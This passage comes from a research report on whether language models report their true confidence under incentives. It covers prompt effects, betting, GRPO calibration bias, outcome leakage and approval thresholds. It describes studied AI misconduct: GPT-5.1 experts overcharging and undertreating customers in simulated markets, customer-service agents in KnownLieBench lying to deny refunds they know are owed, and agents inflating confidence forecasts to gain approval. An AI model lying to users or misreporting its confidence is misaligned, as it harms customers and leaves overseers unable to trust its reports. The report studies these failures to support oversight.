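Changes in wording had far larger effects. When *t* was 0.75, adding a one-line instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions by Moon's models from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of abstentions by less than one percentage point. That share had little room to rise, but in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, it rose by at most 3.4 points.

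Praise can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic and calendar problems under two prompts, one praising caution when unsure and the other praising confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at each reasoning level. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of answers when caution was praised, compared with 4% when confidence was praised, and made 4 confident errors rather than 8. At medium reasoning, accuracy was 62.5% under both prompts. At high reasoning, it was 79% with praise for caution and 67% with praise for confidence, a difference of three answers.

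Ahmed and colleagues interpret the change in hedging as a change of style, and the accuracy figures give little reason to doubt this. Neither prompt tied a payoff to accuracy. A principal who treated the hedges as evidence of the model's belief would partly be seeing the effect of its own prompt. However, the effect sizes are very uncertain because each condition had only 24 runs.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same interpretation with a different measure. It compares the confidence a model states with a figure computed from its internal probabilities. Changing the prompt's tone could raise the stated confidence without making it track the internal figure any better. Even asking the model to reflect its internal probabilities did not reliably bring the two closer.

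In the MASK paper, a system prompt asking for honesty raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points. Many of the benchmark's pressure prompts come close to requesting a falsehood, so the lies it records are better evidence that models obey prompts than that they want to gain anything.

### Betting with pretend money

The size of a model's bet can show how confident it is, even if betting doesn't improve its accuracy. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had six language models answer 100 math and logic questions. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted which answers would be correct. In the control condition, they only said yes or no. In the betting condition, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and were told to finish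 with as many as possible. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

Accuracy was 79.1% without the coins and 81.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.089). The betting models did improve faster over the four rounds, by 12.0 percentage points compared with 2.9, but part of that gap exists because they started 4 points lower. The stakes were more interesting:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
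|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

The models evidently distinguished safer predictions from riskier ones and bet more on the safer ones, which seems to support the strategic reading. But they did not maximize their expected balance, as the instruction required. At even odds, that means betting the maximum on the surest predictions until the coins run out, and one coin on each of the rest. With their balances, the models would have placed roughly 800 bets of 100,000 coins over the nine runs. They placed only 170 bets above 40,000. They spread their coins across bets of different sizes, as a cautious person might, and a principal learns more from these graded stakes than from many maximum bets.

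The design can't show that the coins caused these results, because the betting prompt both changed the goal and gave the models a way to express confidence, which the control prompt did not. A third group that stated a percentage without betting any coins might have produced an equally good signal.

The effect of feedback can also be mistaken for an effect of payment. In a twelve-round game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models estimated how likely someone's reports were to be true. Announcing a quadratic scoring rule without revealing whether the reports were true mostly made the results worse. One smaller OpenAI model answered 50% in all twelve rounds, which guarantees the same score whether or not a report is true, although 50% may also have been its actual estimate for someone it had no information about. Scoring helped once the models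 saw the outcomes, but an honest forecaster would use that evidence with or without a score, so the improvement doesn't show that the models responded to the score.

### Playing the selfish expert

In the experiments described so far, the models had a payoff to consider but nobody to mislead. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran 600 simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 played both the sellers and the buyers of expert advice. Each market had four experts and four customers. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the experts knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed small problems, and an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed away received 1.6. Because the experts knew the diagnosis for certain, the researchers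 did not have to infer what they believed.

With no rules against cheating, a self-interested expert earns most by always giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Customers should expect this, and competition should push the price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves the expert a profit. A customer would still gain 2 on average by coming. GPT-5.1 experts told to maximize their own payoff planned to cheat every time, as predicted, but they charged 7 on average for the expensive treatment, and no customers came. Experts given no objective also always planned to cheat. Those told to care only about fairness, or to maximize the combined payoff, hardly cheated.

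In another version, experts could charge only for the treatment they actually gave. In theory, they should then set prices that earn them the same profit from either treatment, because customers will trust an expert who has nothing to gain by cheating. The self-interested experts came close to this, with average prices of 5 and 9 that earned them a profit of 3 either way. Yet cheating remained widespread among them, and customers stayed away, even though honest treatment at those prices would have given customers 3 on average. All the customers went to the experts with no objective, whose average prices of 4 and 7 made the cheap treatment more profitable. A customer who always received the cheap treatment at that price would get only 1 on average.

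Cheating that earns nothing, at least at average prices, is hard to explain as strategy and looks more like a model playing the part of a selfish seller. The experts given no objective are better evidence of strategy, because they had no such part to play and still chose the profitable fraud in the unregulated market. However, their prompt did ask them to behave like participants in the game and find a strategy. The fraud also continued in games of 16 rounds, where prices fell and customers came, but the self-interested experts kept undertreating almost all of them. When customers could recognize individual experts, the customers earned a total of $55 over the whole game, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying away.

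### When the company gains from a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) comes closer to a real deployment. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, tests 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, insurance claims and debt collection. In 64 of its 112 cases, the customer is owed something the company would prefer not to give. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and the researchers count lies only if it answers correctly. The model is then given a private business goal that favors the company but does not mention lying. In a separate condition, the prompt tells the model to deny the claim and invent a reason.

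With only the business goal, the models lied in about 24% of these conversations on average. With the instruction to lie, the figure was about 69%. The average hides large differences:

| Model, with suspicious customers | Business goal only | Instructed to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

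MiniMax-M2.7 appears to follow instructions and largely ignore incentives. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% of conversations without being told to, which is much closer to strategic behavior, even though the company gained from the lies and the model did not. Some of those false claims could have occurred without the business goal, so the incentive may not explain all of them.

A strategic liar should also lie more when lies are more likely to succeed. The benchmark's simulated customers start out with low, medium or high trust in the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with low-trust customers and 58% with high-trust customers. But across all 18 models, the rate of lying was 24% to 25% at every trust level. This is weak evidence against strategic lying, because the agents weren't told the trust level and could only guess it from the customer's behavior.

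These experiments favor the second reading when the best response requires calculation, such as finding a threshold or pricing against competitors. Models often do exploit a payoff when the profitable act is obvious, such as charging for an expensive treatment and giving a cheap one. This agrees with the finding in section 1 that models follow a payoff table far more reliably than a rule they have to work out. An obvious incentive, such as a coordinator that picks the highest number, is therefore more worrying than a subtle flaw in a scoring formula that appears only in the prompt.

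### Habits left by training

A model that ignores the payoff in its prompt may still be responding to incentives from its training. Many tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. A model trained to do well on such tests will learn to answer every time. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models failed to abstain for this kind of reason.

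Experimenters can test whether a model is responding to a stated payoff or acting out of habit by changing the payoff and checking whether the behavior changes with it. By this test, the constant answering is a habit. GPT-5.5's honesty in KnownLieBench is probably a habit too, since it persisted under both the business goal and the order to lie.

A model's habits can also look like responses to a payoff. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain correctly when the prompt stated a *t* of 0.5 or 0.9. Afterwards it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and almost none at 0.9, as it would if it were following the rule. At 0.3, a value not used in training, it should have answered more than at 0.5, but it answered only 17%. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered at *t* = 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%.

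Training on four values of *t* instead of two worked better. In a single training run, the share of questions the model answered fell from 64% at *t* = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the model behaved sensibly at values between those it was trained on. Asking for a short reply still made it guess again. A developer who tested this model only with the wording used in training would have concluded that it follows the stated payoff.

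## How training can shift a truthful rule's target

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting its belief. But a model in training learns from the scores of individual forecasts, not from its expected score. If the training algorithm rescales those scores before adjusting the model's weights, the model may learn to report something other than its belief, even under a proper rule. In this section, the payment is always a training reward, and the models forecast real events unless noted otherwise.

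### Group-relative policy optimization

Many developers train models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. For a forecasting question with a known outcome, it works as follows:

1. The model forecasts the same question several times. In *AlphaBet*, it makes 16 attempts, each with its own searches and reasoning.
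2. The scoring rule scores every forecast against the outcome.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how far they spread. This gives each forecast its "advantage".
5. It changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce forecasts with a positive advantage, and less likely to produce the others.

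The division in step 4 causes the problem. Suppose a model makes four forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and 70% of events with this kind of evidence happen. The best forecast is then 70%. The table uses the Brier score with its sign reversed, and its last two columns give each forecast's advantage, averaged over many such questions.

| Forecast | Score minus group average, event happens | Score minus group average, event does not happen | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
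|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The forecast with the highest average advantage is 70% without the division and 90% with it. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it does not, so the division cuts the relative weight of the scores for when it does not happen, which count against high forecasts, to about a third.

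This issue does not arise in mathematics, where the right answer to a problem is the same every time. Dividing by the spread therefore affects how much the model learns from that problem, but not which answers it learns to prefer.

### Why the division moves the target

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let *q* be the probability that the evidence supports, and let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the scores for a report *p* if the event happens and if it does not. Across the model's attempts, these scores have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. In a large group, the average advantage of a report *p* is

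*q*(*S*(*p*, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − *q*)(*S*(*p*, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀.

The two averages are the same for every report in the group, so they don't affect which report does best. What remains is an expected score in which *q*/σ₁ has replaced *q*, and (1 − *q*)/σ₀ has replaced 1 − *q*. Scaling these two weights so that they add up to 1 turns them into probabilities. The scoring rule is proper, so the best report is now

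(*q*/σ₁) / (*q*/σ₁ + (1 − *q*)/σ₀).

If *q* is 0.7 and the scores have a spread of 0.1 when the event happens and 0.2 when it does not, this comes to 7/(7 + 1.5), or about 0.82. The training therefore rewards the model for reporting about 82% when its evidence supports 70%. The target would stay at 70% only if the two spreads were equal.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out this effect for yes-or-no events. *AlphaBet* extends it to questions with any number of outcomes, where the algorithm in effect divides each outcome's probability by the spread of the scores for that outcome. This can cause overconfidence, but it can also change which outcome is the favorite. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the new targets are 33%, 40% and 27%. *AlphaBet* also proves that subtracting the group average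 is harmless, because it shortens the average update (by 1/16 for groups of 16) without changing its direction.

For yes-or-no events, the tilt usually pushes toward certainty. A proper rule makes the honest report optimal, so a small change to that report must gain as much on average from one outcome as it loses from the other. Near an honest report of 70%, the score must therefore change 7/3 times as fast when the event does not happen as when it does. If the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 70%, the spread of scores is also about 7/3 times as large when the event does not happen, and the formula gives a target of about 84%. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, the ratio of the spreads is larger and the target rises to 93%, then 97%, and so on. Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback loop in simulations with the log score and a similar bias with the Brier score, and they suspected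 that other strictly proper rules would behave the same way. The calculation supports their suspicion, at least for smooth rules and tightly clustered forecasts.

### What happened in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. They used the log score to train a minimal model that picked a number from 1% to 99% for each category. With standard GRPO, the model learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1% for the others. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies across ten bins, was 0.239. When GRPO didn't divide by the spread of rewards, the error was 0.002. Two other common algorithms that don't use this division, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models.

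They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a yes, the two models were right 67% and 68% of the time, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. It did show up in the average score on held-out questions, which began to fall early in the GRPO run. The researchers kept training to see where the forecasts would settle.

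*AlphaBet* made the same comparison with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched a news archive before forecasting. The researchers trained it under two rewards, each with and without the division, then tested all four versions on 797 question-date pairs, with four forecasts for each. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Training reward | Division by spread | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188 |
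|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on these questions, so training with the log reward and the division made its score worse. Invalid forecasts account for part of the gap between the two Brier-trained versions, because each one received the worst possible score of 2. Without them, the gap would shrink from 0.09 to about 0.04.

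The researchers also compared each pair of models only on forecasts where both gave valid answers. The versions trained without the division still had significantly better scores, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often their top choice was right. The versions trained with the division were more confident and less well calibrated. These tests account for chance in the choice of questions but not in the training runs.

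By this report's definition, the tilted forecast is a misreport, because the training rewards a forecast of 82% more highly than the 70% that the evidence supports. This is true whether training changed only the number the model states or also changed its belief about the event. Calibration figures cannot distinguish these cases, but the tests of belief in section 3 might. If the model said 82% but acted as if the chance were 70%, it would have kept its old belief.

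The same division can also cancel the effect of telling a model how cautious to be. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026), the prompt gives the model a confidence target, and a higher target means a larger penalty for a wrong answer. But if a group contains only two different rewards, dividing by the spread gives the same advantages whether the penalty is mild or severe. The paper proposes subtracting the average and skipping the division, as *AlphaBet* does.

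### Why truthful rules produce different forecasters

Proper rules still differ when training skips the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with five different strictly proper rules. They used 7,076 questions from the news for training and another 965 for testing, and they subtracted the group average but did not divide by the spread. Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two belong to the beta family, which lets a designer choose the probabilities at which errors are penalized most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

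| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | −0.5132 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | −0.5185 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | −0.5273 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | −0.5223 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | −0.5536 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | −0.5585 |

All five rules significantly improved the Brier score. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the log-trained model had the best log score, but this is weak evidence that developers should train on whichever score they care about. The main comparison had only one training run per rule, and the Brier-trained model led on Brier score by 0.0005. When the researchers ran the log and Brier conditions three times each, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The three log runs alone ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670, a wider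 spread than either gap.

The log rule's advantage in calibration held up better, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier rule, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. In all three runs, a statistical breakdown of the errors showed that the Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained models had less systematic bias and less random variation.

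The rules have the same ideal report but differ in how strongly they push a model toward it. As section 2 showed, the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% especially heavily. Forecasting 10% when the evidence supports 2% adds 0.051 to the expected log penalty, while forecasting 58% when the evidence supports 50% adds only 0.013. Both errors add 0.0064 to the expected Brier penalty. Training on the log score therefore pushes a model much harder to correct its forecasts of unlikely events first. The order of corrections would not matter with unlimited training and a model flexible enough to get every forecast right, but these runs lasted 200 steps and used at most 6,400 of the training questions. The same weights also produce every forecast, so a correction to one kind of question can make forecasts on another kind worse.

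This probably explains the poor calibration of the Beta(8,8) model. Its rule penalizes a small error over a thousand times as heavily near 50% as near 10%, yet only 27% of the training questions resolved as yes, so good forecasts would often be low. The rules may also have affected how much the model reasoned. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) per answer, compared with about 360 for the spherical model. The remaining errors are mistakes that training had not yet removed, rather than misreports, because no rule rewarded the model for them.

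### Clipped probabilities, invalid answers and wrong records

The log score has no lower limit, so one confident mistake can outweigh all the other forecasts in a batch. Turtel and colleagues therefore clipped the forecasts, treating any below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. As with the restricted range of reports in section 2, an honest report still has at least as high an expected score as any other, but a model whose honest estimate is 99.95% gets the same score if it reports 100%.

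In its log-score runs, *AlphaBet* instead set a floor of 0.1% on the probability given to the actual outcome and left high probabilities unchanged. This floor has the same flaw as the one in section 2, and *AlphaBet* states that the floored score is not proper. For yes-or-no questions, the flaw affects only beliefs within about 0.3 percentage points of certainty. The main *AlphaBet* runs used the Brier score, which needs no floor.

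Developers also have to decide how to score an answer with no readable probability. It has to score at least as badly as the worst valid forecast, or a model that expects a poor score could do better by not forecasting. Turtel and colleagues set this penalty at −8 for the log score, compared with −6.9 for the worst valid forecast. *AlphaBet* gives an unreadable forecast the worst possible score and subtracts further points for bad formatting. It proves that the formatting penalties leave the best forecast unchanged, provided that the model can forecast optimally and follow the format. The penalties can still affect learning during training. For example, if the algorithm divides scores by their spread within a group, one heavily penalized answer increases the spread and so shrinks the differences between the valid forecasts in that group.

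Errors in the recorded outcomes change which report scores best. A proper rule rewards reporting the probability that the outcome will be recorded as yes, which differs slightly from the probability that the event will happen. If 2% of records are wrong at random, a model that believes 99% does best by reporting about 97%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with such errors, a forecaster that keeps its forecasts within limits short of 0% and 100% beats one that reports its true probabilities under the log score. With 2% errors and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best limits are about 4% and 96%. The problem is realistic, since the paper cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions. The resulting forecasts misreport the model's beliefs only mildly and, unlike those from GRPO, err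 on the side of caution.

### Outcomes that leak into the evidence

A model can also earn an excellent score without forecasting anything. Developers who train and test on past events try to hide everything that came later. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this fails. In feature leakage, later information gets into the material the model reads. In parametric leakage, the outcome was already in the text the model learned from.

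Search engines are a common source of feature leakage. They let users restrict results by date, but a page may have changed since its stated date, or carry a sidebar with current headlines. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. The ranking of results can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned prominent results about US politics, although the date only became associated with US politics in 2021. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 past forecasting questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389, and found that leaks substantially inflated the measured accuracy of forecasts.

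Extra filters help limit leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds three safeguards to the search engine's date filter: a language model that checks each result for later information, date limits on other tools, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions. Some leaks still get through such filters. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter, or 1.37%, stated a fact from after the cutoff. At that rate, an agent that reads 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks were independent. Many of the leaked facts would be irrelevant to the question.

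A stored archive is safer because its pages cannot change. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replay the news from January to March 2026 day by day from an archive of 7.36 million articles, and block the agents' access to the web and to files from later dates. They chose the archive after finding errors in a commercial search service's date filter. *AlphaBet* uses a similar archive, and its proof that the reward favors the best forecast assumes that nothing leaks. Leaks matter more in training than in testing, because a model that learns how to search could learn to look for them. It would then score well in training but find no leaks when forecasting events that had not happened yet.

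Parametric leakage, where a model remembers an outcome from its training text, is harder to rule out. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank and predicts that inflation will rise. The model may have worked this out from the statement or remembered what happened. One test is to give the model only the date and ask for the outcome. Another is to compare versions of a model trained on text up to different dates and see whether each does better on events its training text could have covered.

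Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date of a presidential meeting in November 2023 when the prompt said that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. The release date is a more reliable limit, and all of *AlphaBet*'s training events happened after the release of the model it trained. Training can also create new leaks. If a model learns from one training question who won an election, it also knows the answer when a later training question asks who will win the primary of the winner's party. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model only practices forecasting a short way ahead.

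A model that has read or remembered the result and says 99% is reporting what it believes, so it is not misreporting. The error is in treating its score as evidence of forecasting skill. But *AlphaBet*'s prompt tells the model to forecast "never from prior memory of how this event turned out". A model that remembered an outcome could follow this instruction only by reporting a probability it did not believe, which would worsen its score.

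### Questions that give away their answers

A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a test question from the question alone. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on an old question, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. A model can make the deduction only if it realizes that it is being tested on past events.

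Questions written from news articles have a different weakness, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in a published set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this unless it had happened, so a model that recognizes the style can safely answer yes.

To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on these questions without giving it any news. Although the model had no access to the outcomes, it answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. Adding similar questions with the opposite answer partly fixes the problem, though many of these are still too specific for anyone to have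 asked in advance. Paleka and colleagues recommend using old questions from forecasting sites only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

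## When the forecast decides something the forecaster wants

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if nothing else depends on the report, but in many AI systems something else does. A model may state its confidence in a plan, need that number to be high enough to get permission to carry out the plan, and receive a Brier score once the plan has succeeded or failed. The permission is a second payment, meaning a gain from what the report decides, apart from the score. A second payment can be money, influence or extra reward in training, and the mathematics is the same for all of them.

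*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) sets out the basic model of this conflict. In the paper's example, a company's strategy officer asks the head of a division how likely a new product is to sell well, and will fund it if the probability is above a threshold. The division head gains influence if the officer funds the product and loses it if the product then fails. Her payoff is therefore the score for her forecast plus the value to her of the resulting decision. Decision makers often have to rely on people with a stake in the decision rather than ignore them.

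### Why a cut-off always tempts someone

Suppose the principal approves every report at or above a cut-off, and a forecaster would have to add *d* to its belief to reach it. As in section 1, if approval is worth *b* to the forecaster and the Brier score has a weight of *w*, inflation pays whenever

*b* > *wd*².

Zhou and colleagues also show that no finite weight on the score can remove the incentive to lie. The forecaster gets all of *b* by moving its forecast to the cut-off, however small the move, while the score it expects to lose shrinks with the square of the move. Some beliefs will therefore always be close enough to the cut-off that the forecaster gains more than it loses by lying.

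The width of this tempting range is √(*b*/*w*), which is about 32 percentage points with the bonus of 0.10 and the weight of 1 from section 1. The coordinator there is meant to select forecasts of at least 80%, but it would select any payoff-maximizing forecaster whose belief is above about 48%. Multiplying the score's weight by four would shrink the range to 16 points, and multiplying it by a hundred would shrink it to 3. At the other extreme, the agents that Arghal and colleagues study earn a fee with no score at all.

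Boutilier points out that a principal who keeps the cut-off secret weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Suppose approval is worth 0.04, the score has a weight of 1, and the forecaster thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Within that range, each percentage point the forecaster adds to its report raises its chance of approval by 5 percentage points. A forecaster that believes the probability is 75% then does best by reporting 85%.

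### Why the best approval rule causes misreports

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that any approval rule that leads to the right decisions, not just a simple cut-off, will make some agents misreport. In the paper's model, an agent privately knows the probability that its proposed action will succeed. The scoring rule is already in place, perhaps because another team trained the agent, so the principal can choose only how the chance of approval depends on the report. The principal announces this approval rule before the agent reports.

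Suppose the principal gains 1 if an approved action succeeds, loses 1.5 if it fails, and gets 0 if it withholds approval. It breaks even at a 60% chance of success. The argument then has four steps:

1. The principal does best if it approves every agent with a belief above 60% and no agent with a belief below 60%.
2. No report below 60% can then have any chance of approval. If a report of 50% had some chance, an agent that believed 50% could get that chance by telling the truth.
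3. Some higher report must bring certain approval, or the good agents would not all get through. The chance of approval is therefore zero over one range and reaches 100% later, which rules out a straight-line relationship between the report and the chance of approval.
4. Certain approval cannot begin at 60%, because agents just below 60% would then inflate their reports slightly and get in. It has to begin some distance above 60%, and agents with beliefs in between must inflate their reports to get the approval that the principal wants them to have.

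A straight-line rule would also cause misreports, but milder ones. Suppose the chance of approval equals the report and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent. Under the Brier score, the agent then does best to report 2 percentage points more than it believes, unless its belief is already close to 100%. The principal can recover the belief by subtracting 2 points but still makes poor decisions, since an agent with a 30% chance of success gets approval 32% of the time. Only approval rules that ignore the report keep every agent honest.

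### How a raised bar still sorts agents

The principal can accept the misreports and set the bar high enough to allow for them. Lovén and Tarkoma call the right bar the reserve. It is the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would lose as much in score as approval is worth. Under the Brier score, with a break-even point of 0.6 and approval worth 0.04 in units of score, the reserve *r* solves

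(*r* − 0.6)² = 0.04,

which gives a bar of 0.8. The table shows what agents with different beliefs do.

| Belief | Expected score lost by reporting 80% | Gain from reporting 80% instead of the belief | Best report | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0900 | −0.0500 | 50% | No |
| 59% | 0.0441 | −0.0041 | 59% | No |
| 61% | 0.0361 | +0.0039 | 80% | Yes |
| 70% | 0.0100 | +0.0300 | 80% | Yes |
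| 85% | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 85% | Yes |

Agents with beliefs between 60% and 80% all report 80%, and the rest report their true beliefs. The principal approves exactly the agents it would have approved if it could read their beliefs. If it had set the threshold at 60%, it would have approved every agent with a belief above 40%, and the principal loses 0.5 on average when it approves an agent with a 40% chance of success.

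The decisions are right even though the forecasts are inflated. A report of 80% could stand for any belief from 60% to 80%, and no correction can recover the actual belief. This does no harm if the principal uses the report only to decide on approval, but Lovén and Tarkoma describe a triage score that a clinician also reads. The clinician would see the inflated number and have no bar to correct for it. Averaging several inflated forecasts would not remove the inflation, because they all err in the same direction.

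### What the principal has to know

To set the bar, the principal needs to know its own break-even point, the scoring rule, and how much the agent values approval relative to its score. It does not need to know how many good and bad agents there are, whereas the best reserve price in an auction depends on how much bidders are likely to be willing to pay.

The value of approval is the hardest of these to find out, because it depends on how the agent was trained. If the principal sets the bar at 80% but approval is really worth 0.09, agents with beliefs from 50% upward will inflate their reports and be approved. If approval is worth only 0.01, agents with beliefs between 60% and 70% will not inflate, and the principal will wrongly reject them. The right bar also depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, the same break-even point and the same approval value of 0.04 give a bar of about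 73%. A principal that kept the bar at 80% would wrongly reject agents with beliefs between 60% and about 68%.

The scheme also assumes that agents send whichever report pays best. If an agent honestly reports its belief of 70%, it falls short of the 80% bar and the principal loses a good plan. The evidence that language models behave as the scheme requires is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined contracts in a roughly rational way, given their own stated chances of success. But many of the models in section 3 hardly reacted to large changes in a stated penalty. A principal that raises its bar without checking how its model responds could penalize honesty.

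The bar also does not correct sincere mistakes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that AI agents systematically overestimate their chances of success. An agent that believes its chance is 70% when it is actually 50% will report 80% and get approval.

### When approval is worth too much

Under the Brier score, an agent at the 60% break-even point loses at most 0.16 by inflating its forecast, which happens when it reports 100%. If approval is worth more than 0.16 to the agent, no approval threshold is high enough to deter it from inflating. If approval is worth 0.25, for example, every agent with a belief above 50% would be willing to report 100%.

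The principal can then refuse every report below 100% and approve a report of 100% with a probability of 0.16/0.25, or 64%. This brings the expected value of approval back down to 0.16, so only agents with beliefs above 60% report 100%. The principal makes no bad approvals but loses 36% of the gain from good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that refuses every agent below the break-even point does better. They leave open whether a rule that approved a few bad agents could do better overall.

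Under the log score, a high enough bar always exists, because the expected loss in score from reporting 100% is unlimited. But if the developer treats all forecasts above 99.9% as 99.9%, as in one experiment in section 4, that loss is limited again. For an agent at the 60% break-even point, the limit would be about 2.1.

### Why the approval rule must be steep

Lovén and Tarkoma doubt that a real approval process can switch from "never" to "always" at a single number. A rule that raises the chance of approval gradually can sort agents just as well if the slope is steep enough. Under the Brier score, the minimum slope is 2 divided by the distance between the break-even point and the bar. Here that is 2/0.2, or 10, so the chance of approval can rise from zero at a report of 70% to certainty at 80%.

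The reason is that some agents believe barely more than 60% but report 80%. Such an agent could improve its expected score by about 0.004 by lowering its report one percentage point. It will stay at 80% only if lowering the report would reduce its expected value from approval by at least 0.004. Since certain approval is worth 0.04, the one-point drop must reduce the chance of approval by at least 10 percentage points.

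Suppose instead that the chance of approval rises from zero at a report of 60% to certainty at 80%, which is half the required slope. Agents near the break-even point then inflate their reports by 10 points. An agent that believes 65% reports 75% and gets approval three times in four, although the principal would like to approve it every time. An agent that believes 58% reports 68% and gets approval 40% of the time, although the principal would like to refuse it. The loss grows roughly with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so it is small if the slope is only slightly too low.

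The less approval is worth, the steeper the rule has to be. If approval is worth 0.01, the bar falls to 70% and agents inflate by 10 points at most, but the required slope doubles to 20.

### Cancelling the second payment

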